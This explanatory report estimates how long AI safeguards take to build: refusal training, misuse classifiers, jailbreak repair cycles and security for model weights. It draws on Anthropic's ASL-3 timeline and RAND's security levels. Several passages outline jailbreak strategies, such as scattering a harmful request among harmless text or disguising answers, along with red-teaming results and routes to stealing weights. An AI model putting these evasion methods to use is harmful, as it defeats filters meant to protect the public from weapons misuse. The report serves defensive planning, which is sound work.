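# How long different AI safeguards take to put in place, and which must start first

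## What a safeguard's lead time is and how to measure it

In AI policy, a safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to keep a dangerous AI capability from causing harm. Some safeguards limit what people can get out of a model. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests, and a misuse classifier, which is a separate model, checks requests and answers and blocks harmful exchanges. Other safeguards protect the model from theft. A trained model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Safeguards also include laws, technical standards and the public bodies that apply them. Some safeguards take weeks to build and others take years, and if one arrives after the dangerous model, people are without its protection in the meantime.

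Different dangers require different amounts of advance warning. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable in cybersecurity that companies with early access warned of a threat to critical US infrastructure. Firms such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and patch holes in their software before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that these defenders may have needed only a few weeks. They expect biological risks to be harder to prepare for, because vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment have to exist before the model that makes them necessary.

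Developers build deadlines of this sort into their own safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the promises attached to these thresholds if-then commitments, because if a model reaches the threshold, the developer must respond in a way set in advance. At least 12 companies had published or announced such policies by the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

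The date of need is the day by which a safeguard must be in place. It is usually the day a model crosses a threshold, rather than the day it goes on sale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern once it exists, even if no customer can use it yet. Security for the weights therefore has to be ready as soon as the weights exist, while a filter on customers' requests isn't needed until customers can use the model.

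Developers can only estimate these dates in advance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, has developers forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. People disagree widely about such forecasts, but the method for calculating lead times is the same whichever date is used.

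### The latest start date

Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to build a safeguard to the day it is in place. "In place" is a demanding phrase here: the safeguard is operating, someone has tested it against the threat it is meant for, and it binds those it covers. With those two definitions the formula is a subtraction:

latest start date = date of need − lead time

Suppose a developer expects a model to cross a threshold on 1 January 2029. A safeguard that takes 18 months must start by 1 July 2027, while one that takes six weeks can wait until 20 November 2028. One that takes four years should have started by 1 January 2025. Because that date has passed, the developer can only shorten the work, postpone the model or accept a period without protection.

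Project planners have used the same subtraction for decades. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives it in its *Appendix IV* as late finish minus duration plus one day. The extra day is added because a one-day task starts and finishes on the same date, but it makes no practical difference over months or years.

An error in either term has the same effect. If the model arrives six months early, or the safeguard takes six months longer than planned, there is a six-month gap in protection.

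Under this formula, an if-then commitment, read literally, makes every safeguard late unless its lead time is zero, because work starts only when the model crosses the threshold, which is when the safeguard is needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which a company promised a list of information security measures "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in the dangerous areas. The paper also criticizes a developer for leaving the details of its safeguards until shortly before deployment, and recommends doing as much planning as possible before development, in case the finished model proves more dangerous than expected. Some policies include early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds, which recover part of the lead time. How much they recover depends on how long before the danger the warning comes and on whether the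 safeguard takes weeks or years.

### When the clock starts and when it stops

Two people can give very different lead times for the same safeguard without either being wrong, partly because they may start counting at different points, such as the first research, the decision to build, or the day the money arrives.

The lead time for the strictest level of AI security depends heavily on when counting starts. RAND, a US research organisation, ranks protection for model weights from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. A non-profit task force on SL5 began work in March 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer activate it within six months of choosing to do so. Six months is the lead time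 for a developer who decides after others have done the preparation. Counted from the founding of the task force, the same protection would take between about three and nearly five years. Both figures are based on aims and have not yet been measured, but a reader who planned around the six months alone could start years too late.

Lead time also depends on whether anyone has built the safeguard before. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission chapter spent nine months on it. They recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, and thought a review might not need to be as deep as the original exercise. Repeats normally take less work because the first attempt includes the arguments about what the safeguard should be, and later ones can reuse the answers. So the time taken by a second or third version is a poor guide for an organisation starting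 from nothing, and the time taken by the first ever version may overestimate how long later organisations will need.

Lead-time figures are most misleading about when a safeguard is finished, because people can claim success at several points. In an invented example, a government decides in January 2026 to regulate dangerous models and publishes a bill. Parliament passes it in January 2027, and its duties bind developers from January 2028. The enforcement agency has no inspectors until it wins a budget in mid-2028, and its first team is ready to examine a developer in July 2029. The law took one year to pass, two to take effect, and three and a half to have inspectors ready. Only the last figure meets the definition of "in place". The law does some good before then, since careful firms will respect a duty that nobody checks, but less careful firms are the greater concern.

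Staffing is a real problem. When they published the EU chapter, its chairs called for the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment, which had hired leading technical experts without having any regulation to enforce. Either the inspectors or the law can evidently come first, but the lead time ends only when a country has both.

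In an invented example, a company decides on 1 March to add a misuse classifier to its chatbot, and engineers switch it on six weeks later, on 12 April, before anyone has tried to defeat it. In June an outside tester tries, and within a day finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguard. The engineers retrain the classifier, the tester attacks again, and on 19 July the classifier withstands the attack. The company's April announcement implied a lead time of six weeks, but the lead time was 20 weeks because the classifier wasn't shown to work until July. Without the tester, the lead time would not have ended then, because the flaw would have gone unfixed.

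A successful test also covers only what the tester tried. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that the deployed system has. If the company in the example later lets its chatbot run code and search the web, the July result no longer shows that the filter works, because the filter is switched on but untested in the new system.

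### Parallel steps and long-lead items

Most safeguards are projects with several steps, and adding up the steps gives the wrong total whenever two of them can run side by side. Suppose a developer wants a secure server room for its weights, again by 1 January 2029. The work has four steps, with invented durations:

| Step | Must wait for | Duration | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the room and its security | nothing | 3 months | 1 June 2027 | none |
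| Order and receive special hardware | the design | 12 months | 1 September 2027 | none |
| Build the room | the design | 8 months | 1 January 2028 | 4 months |
| Install, test and repair | hardware and room | 4 months | 1 September 2028 | none |

The durations add up to 27 months, but the project takes 19 because the builders work while the hardware is on order. The longest chain of dependent steps, which planners call the critical path, sets the project's shortest possible duration. Here that chain is design, hardware and installation (3 + 12 + 4 months). The latest start dates in the table come from subtracting each duration in turn, working backwards from the deadline. A step with two predecessors can start only after both are finished. In GAO's example of a new house, workers can test the furnace only after both the gas meter and the electricity meter are installed.

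Slack, also called float, is the time a step can slip before it delays the end date. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* asks planners to identify both the critical path and the float, which together show where to focus attention. Extra builders who finish the room in four months instead of eight save no time, because the hardware still takes twelve. A supplier who delivers the hardware in six months instead of twelve saves only four months, because the building work then becomes the critical path. So even if a technology will halve the time one task takes, planners can't tell how much that will shorten a safeguard's lead time without knowing where the task sits in the schedule.

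A long-lead item is a component that a project must order or begin well before the rest because it cannot be hurried later. The idea is routine in large engineering projects. The US Department of Energy's *Identification of Long Lead Procurements* covers the equipment and materials that a project must order before physical construction begins to avoid holding up the work. In the server-room example, if the developer orders the hardware on the first day, alongside the design, delivery ends at month 12 and the building work at month 11, and the project takes 16 months instead of 19.

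Ordering early is risky because the design may change and leave the buyer with equipment that does not fit. Budget rules can also hinder early orders, since they tend to favour funding a whole project at once. US defence procurement rules, in *217.103 Definitions*, treat advance procurement as an exception to the full funding policy, which allows officials to buy long-lead items in a fiscal year before the one in which they buy the finished product. A developer or ministry that wants to start preparing an AI safeguard before anyone has approved all of it may need a similar exception.

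The long-lead items in AI security are fairly clear. Thiergart and colleagues devote the first version of their standard to them: buildings, hardware procurement and organisational capability, which "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". AI accelerators, the processors that run large models, would for example need built-in features to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the surrounding computer. Such features take years to develop, so a developer has to approach the manufacturer while it is still settling the chip's architecture. After that, even a developer with money must wait for the next generation of chips or find another way to protect the weights.

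A step that depends on a research discovery does not fit into a table. For example, the same standard requires screening outside data for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and may stay unsolved. A planner can estimate how long a delivery will take with some confidence, but may have no sound way to estimate how long a discovery will take. If a discovery is on the critical path, the lead time of the whole safeguard is unknown.

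### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers met the problem of starting early enough before AI policy did. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the public-key encryption in wide use today, and organisations need years to replace it. Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the Institute for Quantum Computing at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the question of timing to three quantities. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to quantum-resistant methods, and z the number of years until the quantum threat becomes real. Confidentiality fails if

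x + y > z

The organisation keeps sending messages under the old encryption until the migration ends in year y. The last of those messages has to stay secret for another x years, until year x + y. An eavesdropper who stored a copy can read it once a quantum computer can break the old encryption, so the secret gets out too early if that happens before year x + y.

*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) gives two examples. If quantum computers are 10 years away and an organisation needs 11 years to retool, it is already too late, even if none of its old messages need to stay secret. If quantum computers are 15 years away and information must stay secret for five years, the organisation has less than 10 years to retool.

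The migration time y applies directly to AI safeguards as their lead time, and z is the time left until the date of need. The secrecy period x generally does not apply. The formula includes it because an attacker can intercept a message now and read it years later with better tools. A conversation that took place before a model became dangerous does not become dangerous later because the misuse filter was added afterwards. With x set to zero, a safeguard is late if y > z, which means its latest start date has already passed.

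Security must be ready on the day the dangerous weights first exist, because a thief keeps the copy for good and later improvements in security can't get it back. This permanence makes stolen weights look like an exception, but it is already reflected in the date of need, so adding a secrecy period would count it twice.

Another difference is who controls z. A bank replacing its encryption has no say over when somebody builds a quantum computer, but an AI developer has some say over when it trains or releases its next model. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time a response takes with the interval between consequential changes to AI systems, and they note that deployment can wait until the response is ready.

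Mosca advised that the urgent task for many organisations in 2015 was to analyse their weak points and prepare for a later transition, but that they did not yet need a drastic overhaul. Meeting a safeguard's latest start date means starting the first step on its critical path by then, and that step often takes few resources.

### Three kinds of evidence

Figures for lead times come from records, from judgement and from plans, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

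An observed duration is the time between two recorded events, such as the start and end of the nine months of drafting on the EU chapter. GAO rightly wants planners to base durations on historical data, but observed durations have faults. They exist only for finished projects, so their average leaves out projects that stalled and is too short. They may also come from people who were in no hurry, which makes them too long as a guide to an emergency. Each duration also applies only to the work between its own start and finish, so planners can't use the nine months it took to write a voluntary document to estimate how long a regulator takes to enforce one.

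When nobody has finished building a safeguard, we have to rely on expert estimates of its lead time. One such estimate is that security features in chips take years to develop. It comes from a task force that draws on security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators, so it is informed. But "years" could mean two or six, which is too vague to tell us whether the features would be ready for a model due in three years. An estimate is more useful when it includes a range and the assumptions behind it.

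Target dates are the weakest evidence of the three. The SL5 task force's date of 2028 or 2029 is a goal for something nobody has built yet. Targets are often based on when a safeguard is needed rather than on how long the work will take. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Because the target is so close to the expected need, it may have been chosen to match it, and it would be circular to derive a lead time from the target and then conclude that the safeguard will be ready in time. In its own field, GAO separates targets from forecasts. Planners fix a baseline, the "target schedule", and compare it with forecasts that they update from actual progress, so that they can see any slip.

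Uncertainty in the lead time also affects when work must start. A schedule risk analysis, another of GAO's practices, simulates a project many times with varying durations to estimate how much reserve time the project needs for a given level of confidence. Suppose the server room has a 50% chance of being ready within 19 months and a 90% chance of being ready within 26. A developer that accepts a 50% chance can start on 1 June 2027, but one that wants a 90% chance has to start on 1 November 2026.

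## Misuse classifiers and refusal training: weeks to months

Safeguards against misuse are mostly software, so a developer can build them without waiting for a server room or a new generation of chips. A developer that already has a working misuse classifier can retrain it in an afternoon. Anthropic's first classifier took between three months and almost two years to reach customers, depending on when you start counting. Judging by the steps with known durations, testing the classifier and reducing its false alarms probably took far longer than training it.

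### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will help with a harmful request as readily as with any other. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same request and mark one answer in each pair as better. They use these pairs to train a second model to score answers, then train the original model to write answers that score well. In refusal training, the better answer to a harmful request is one that declines it.

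The marking has to reward helpfulness too, or a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes one way to do this. Anthropic generated requests of varying harmfulness, collected several answers to each, and automatically checked the answers for refusals, policy violations and usefulness. If either answer in a pair broke the policy, Anthropic preferred the one that broke it less; otherwise, it preferred the more helpful one. On internal tests, the new model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor, or 31% fewer when it reasoned at length before answering.

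Refusal training is part of making the model, so its lead time is part of the model's schedule, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model. It is also fairly easy to get around. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that widely known jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most models of the time. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject rather than just one or two.

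Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that refusal training added little protection against determined attackers. They tested prompts sampled from people who had tried to break their system. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with it to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the requests reduced the figure to 2%, and adding a second on the answers reduced it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model answered few of the prompts harmfully, probably because the attackers had heavily reworded their questions to get past the filters.

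### How developers build a misuse classifier

A misuse classifier is a separate model, so a prompt that defeats the chatbot's own training still has to get past it. Developers start by deciding what to block. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere about how an amateur might use a model to make a weapon. It then wrote a list of permitted and forbidden uses in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. An example from Sharma and colleagues permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's version for customers also had a category for uses that are relevant to weapons but could be legitimate.

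Next, the developer needs far more examples of every category than people could write by hand, so a model without refusal training generates requests and answers. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests so that the classifier also learns what to let through.

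The team trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it, cutting it off if the score passes a threshold. People expect to see an answer as it is written, so the second classifier has to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent conversations. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. One limit allowed false alarms to rise by no more than half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chats.

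Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, took much longer. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the research, 183 of them spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. They did find an error in the surrounding software that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. It let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

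The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to go into service. The researchers then added many more permitted uses to the constitution, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. An improved classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. A narrower one for chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

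Computing takes hardly any of the calendar time. According to Anthropic's deployment report, creating a new classifier from fresh attack data takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, though putting it into production can take days more. Faster training would therefore barely shorten the critical path, in the sense used for the server room. The long steps are having specialists decide what is dangerous, letting attackers try to break the safeguard for long enough that their failure is evidence it works, and finding out which innocent users it blocks.

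### The ASL-3 deployment timeline

ASL-3 includes deployment safeguards, which limit misuse, and security safeguards, which protect the model's weights. The deployment safeguards are the best case for measuring lead time because Anthropic published several of their dates. The company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 (Wu, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, 2025). It judged the model safe under its existing protections, but saw it improve on tests related to biological weapons. After the launch, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model, and it activated the safeguards with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

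Anthropic has not given the day of the decision, so 87 days is the longest the work can have taken from that point. Earlier starting points give longer durations:

| Starting point | Date | Time to activation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes the policy that commits it to such safeguards | September 2023 | about 20 months |
| First bounty for universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards | 8 August 2024 | 287 days |
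| Publication of the classifier method | 3 February 2025 | 108 days |
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by the decision | 24 February 2025 | at most 87 days |

The August date comes from Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was already developing its next generation of safeguards by then, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, so even 287 days leaves out some of the work. On the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, its system card reported "significant progress" towards ASL-3 and a substantial probability that the next model would need it. The 87 days therefore cover only the last stage of the project. They are a fair estimate for a developer with a tested prototype and a trained team, but much too short for one with neither.

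Anthropic spent some of those last months on problems that outsiders had exposed. From 3 to 10 February it let the public attack a classifier for chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. For five days nobody got answers to all eight test questions. Then four people did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker, because the company kept the classifier unchanged throughout and gave them automatic feedback on their answers. Still, the prototype had succeeded against two months of invited attacks, while a larger group broke this classifier, which used the same general method, within a week.

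In May Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the version it was about to release. The company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) gives 18 May as the closing date, four days before activation. That left little time for a major redesign if the testers had found a basic flaw. They and other red-teamers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had a fix for each.

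The deployment half of ASL-3 met the full definition of "in place" on 22 May, with some qualifications. In automated tests, the final classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. But the attacks were mostly known ones, and Anthropic itself judged whether the results were good enough. The classifiers produced in the 87 days at first covered only biological weapons.

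Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. It publicly explained that acting early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. If it had waited for a model to cross the ASL-3 threshold, it would have had to delay that model's release until the filter was ready or release it without one.

### Repairing a classifier after a jailbreak

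Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks after the launch, and aimed to reinforce its classifiers against each one "within days to weeks", depending on how serious it was. The plan relies on research in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). *Rapid Response* tested how fast a defender could recover, using models of that time, including GPT-4o, because developers had announced strong defences that attackers publicly broke within hours.

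The researchers took six known jailbreaking strategies and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 attempted variations on each strategy, and the researchers retrained a classifier on these and on harmless requests. New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified attacks that the classifier had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Most of the benefit came from the variations. Across both sorts of attack, the average success rate was 12% after retraining on the original examples alone and about 1.3% with the full set of variations.

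Anthropic repeated the exercise on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming and split them by date, which is closer to the real problem of stopping future attacks with past data. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that retraining works against attackers who refine an existing idea, but it is less reassuring about attackers with a new one. Anthropic concedes that some attacks will need entirely different defences. Its plan allows one to ten days for most adjustments to a classifier, and weeks to months for new techniques or a change of architecture.

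A developer can start fixing a jailbreak only after learning about it. Anthropic pays people to report jailbreaks, checks past conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. An attacker who tells nobody may keep a working jailbreak for longer than the repair figures indicate.

For jailbreaks that do become public, the share of time in which users are exposed is roughly

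exposed share = days from publication to repair ÷ days between new jailbreaks

In a pre-launch estimate from May 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair took five days, such jailbreaks would have to appear at least 25 to 50 days apart for the estimate to hold. With ten-day repairs, they would have to appear at least 50 to 100 days apart. Meeting the estimate therefore requires jailbreaks to be hard enough to find that they appear rarely, as well as fast repairs.

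Peng and colleagues argue that repairing a classifier quickly works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer can fix it before much harm is done. If one answer can cause serious harm, a fix the next day is too late.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what a change of architecture involved at Anthropic. Researchers there had found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, so that the classifier on requests missed it. They could also have the chatbot disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question, which the classifier on answers had not. Retraining could not fully fix this, because each classifier saw only half of the conversation.

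The new design reads the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses, but it took 50% more compute to run. The team made up for the extra compute by screening all traffic with a light check and sending only suspicious conversations to a heavier one. In the final version, the light check adds almost no compute because it reads internal signals that the chatbot already produces as it writes.

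| Design | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and convincing. The gain in robustness from the earlier design to the final version is less certain because it rests on few discovered weaknesses. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial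 effort and automated tools.

Before relying on the final version, the team ran it on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without affecting them. The trial ended nearly 11 months after Anthropic announced the original method in February 2025. The replacement may have taken much less time than that, because the team may have started well after February, but the upper limit of 11 months suggests that replacing an architecture belongs at the "months" end of Anthropic's range. Customers had the older protection in the meantime.

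### When legitimate and harmful requests look alike

OpenAI also built a biology filter in 2025, with a different first stage. Cunningham and colleagues write that a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that needs more compute checks it for harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites the GPT-5 system card as an example of another company adopting bioweapon classifiers similar to its own. OpenAI released that card in August 2025, about three months after ASL-3 and six months after Anthropic published its method. Those six months don't tell us how long OpenAI took to build its filter, because it may have started before February.

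Sorting by topic suits biological weapons because most people never ask a chatbot about anything close to them, but specialists still run into the filter. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on new attacks, false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought it could fix this by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology, but that requires another round of writing, training and testing.

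Cybersecurity is harder because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its wording. A maintainer who wants to patch a program and a criminal who wants to break into it can both ask a model to find the flaw. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find flaws it could patch. If the two requests are identical, a filter can't block the criminal without also blocking the maintainer, even with more training examples.

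Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, which passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The filtered public release came six to ten weeks after the restricted one, but the filter may have taken longer to build, since Anthropic could have started on it before April.

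Anthropic met that date partly by accepting an imprecise filter. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the filter might block some harmless requests at first and that it would improve the safeguards after the launch. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic had reduced false alarms before ASL-3 went live. A developer in a hurry can therefore have a cyber filter within weeks, but one that security professionals can work with takes longer, and how much longer is unknown.

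The alternative is to check who is asking. Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers after manually reviewing the organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules. For cybersecurity, it gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers a separate model, Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Reviews are slow, the work grows with the number of customers, and a thief can still steal an approved customer's password. In a field with many legitimate users, such as cybersecurity, the reviews may well take longer than putting the classifier in place.

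### Two objections to "weeks to months"

These figures arguably count only the last stage of years of research. Researchers described similar attacks on machine-learning systems more than ten years ago, and Peng and colleagues quote an assessment that a decade of work on defending image recognition against such attacks had made "limited progress". When Anthropic committed in 2023 to solving what it called a "challenging technical problem", nobody had shown that a developer could make universal jailbreaks hard to find without unacceptable drawbacks, so a planner that year would have had no sound basis for promising a filter by May 2025.

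That uncertainty has since shrunk for biological and chemical weapons. The method is public, and a developer can adapt it to a new danger by writing a new constitution, as Sharma and colleagues did for chemical weapons. "Weeks to months" is a reasonable lead time for a developer that has the method and the staff, if the dangerous use differs clearly from normal use. A developer that has never built such a classifier should plan on closer to the 287 days. Neither estimate applies to a danger for which the method fails, because the plan then depends on discovering a method that works.

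A misuse classifier can count as "in place" even though it needs constant repair and is not unbreakable. Anthropic set out to stop someone with basic scientific training who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a filter that sometimes fails can still be useful against that person. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a weapon that takes ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which the researchers admit is a simplification. One good jailbreak would probably help with several steps at once.

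Much therefore depends on whether the attacker needs help for weeks. Anthropic was not certain of this, and acknowledged in its deployment report that a novice might get a complete plan from the model quickly and then carry it out alone. In that case a five-day gap could be enough, and a classifier that is often under repair would protect much less than its average performance suggests.

The lead time of a misuse classifier can end on a definite day, but the work continues, and the developer has to arrange for it in advance. On the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, it moved its testers to a new bounty on the live system, which now runs under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for "continuous assessment". The company also promised to reassess the safeguards at least once a year and to take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that seriously weakened its case for them. If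 a developer trained a good classifier and then reassigned the team, the safeguard would last only until someone published the next universal jailbreak.

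## Securing model weights: about a year against criminals, several years against states

A misuse classifier runs on the developer's own servers, so it can't block misuse of a stolen copy of the model. A thief can also train away the model's refusals, and avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4 with the cost of running such a model, estimated at half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

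Protecting model weights from criminals mostly requires ordinary corporate security, carried out thoroughly, and RAND thought developers could do most of the urgent work in about a year. Protecting them from the most capable states requires buildings, chips and vetted staff that developers don't yet have, and published estimates and targets for this range from two to five years.

### RAND's five levels

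RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and judged which attackers could carry out each one. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3.

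| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, a modern cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, software that makes copying harder, a programme to detect insider threats |
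| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, specialised hardware for every outside connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, hardware from extremely reliable suppliers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, both concern attacks by states, but they assume very different amounts of effort. A leading cyber power can run SL4 attacks more than 100 times a year, and reserves SL5 attacks for a handful of targets. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that the state has built up over decades.

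RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator controls all eight, an attacker could get through them all by bribing that person.

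### A year for the urgent work

In 2024 RAND named eight urgent priorities for leading AI developers:

- write a security plan centred on theft of the weights
- move all copies to a few monitored systems
- cut the number of people with access
- harden the software through which people use the weights
- set up insider-threat programmes
- build several layers of defence
- hire skilled outsiders to attack the system
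- adopt confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them

RAND judged most of these feasible "within about a year given prioritization", but considered confidential computing harder than the rest. Five of the eight are among RAND's SL3 measures: restricted access, hardened software, insider-threat programmes, layered defences and advanced outside testing. One year is therefore an expert estimate for much of SL3, but not all of it. SL3 also requires, for example, suppliers that are about as secure as the developer and a security team that has dealt with state-backed hackers. A developer that hasn't finished SL2 would need longer.

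Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force on SL5, gave a rough estimate of developers' progress in *Security*, a talk from May 2025. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few may have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. She stressed that the companies don't publish this information. If she was right, most developers had not reached SL3 a year after RAND's report. This is consistent with RAND's estimate, which assumed that developers would make the work a priority, but it suggests that planners shouldn't take that priority for granted.

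The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, and differed only over details at SL3. They disagreed about the basic requirements for SL4 and SL5, so estimates of how long it takes to reach those levels are much less certain.

### ASL-3 security: 20 months, with a change of scope

RAND's estimate can be compared with how long Anthropic took to put its ASL-3 security measures in place. As with the classifiers, about 20 months passed between the September 2023 policy that first defined ASL-3 and activation on 22 May 2025. The activation announcement described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved software on employees' computers.

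Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Such a limit works because models are very large:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data

If a model takes up two terabytes and only 100 kilobytes can leave each second, a thief needs 231 days to copy it, which gives staff a long time to notice. A limit set in software is fairly quick to add, but an attacker who controls the software can remove it, so RAND wants the limit in hardware at SL4. Some of RAND's interviewees thought this measure extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

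On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. These were people who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The 20 months are therefore only a minimum for the original scope, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 without claiming protection against those insiders. They may also overstate the time required for the narrower scope, since Anthropic spent almost all of that time working towards a broader standard.

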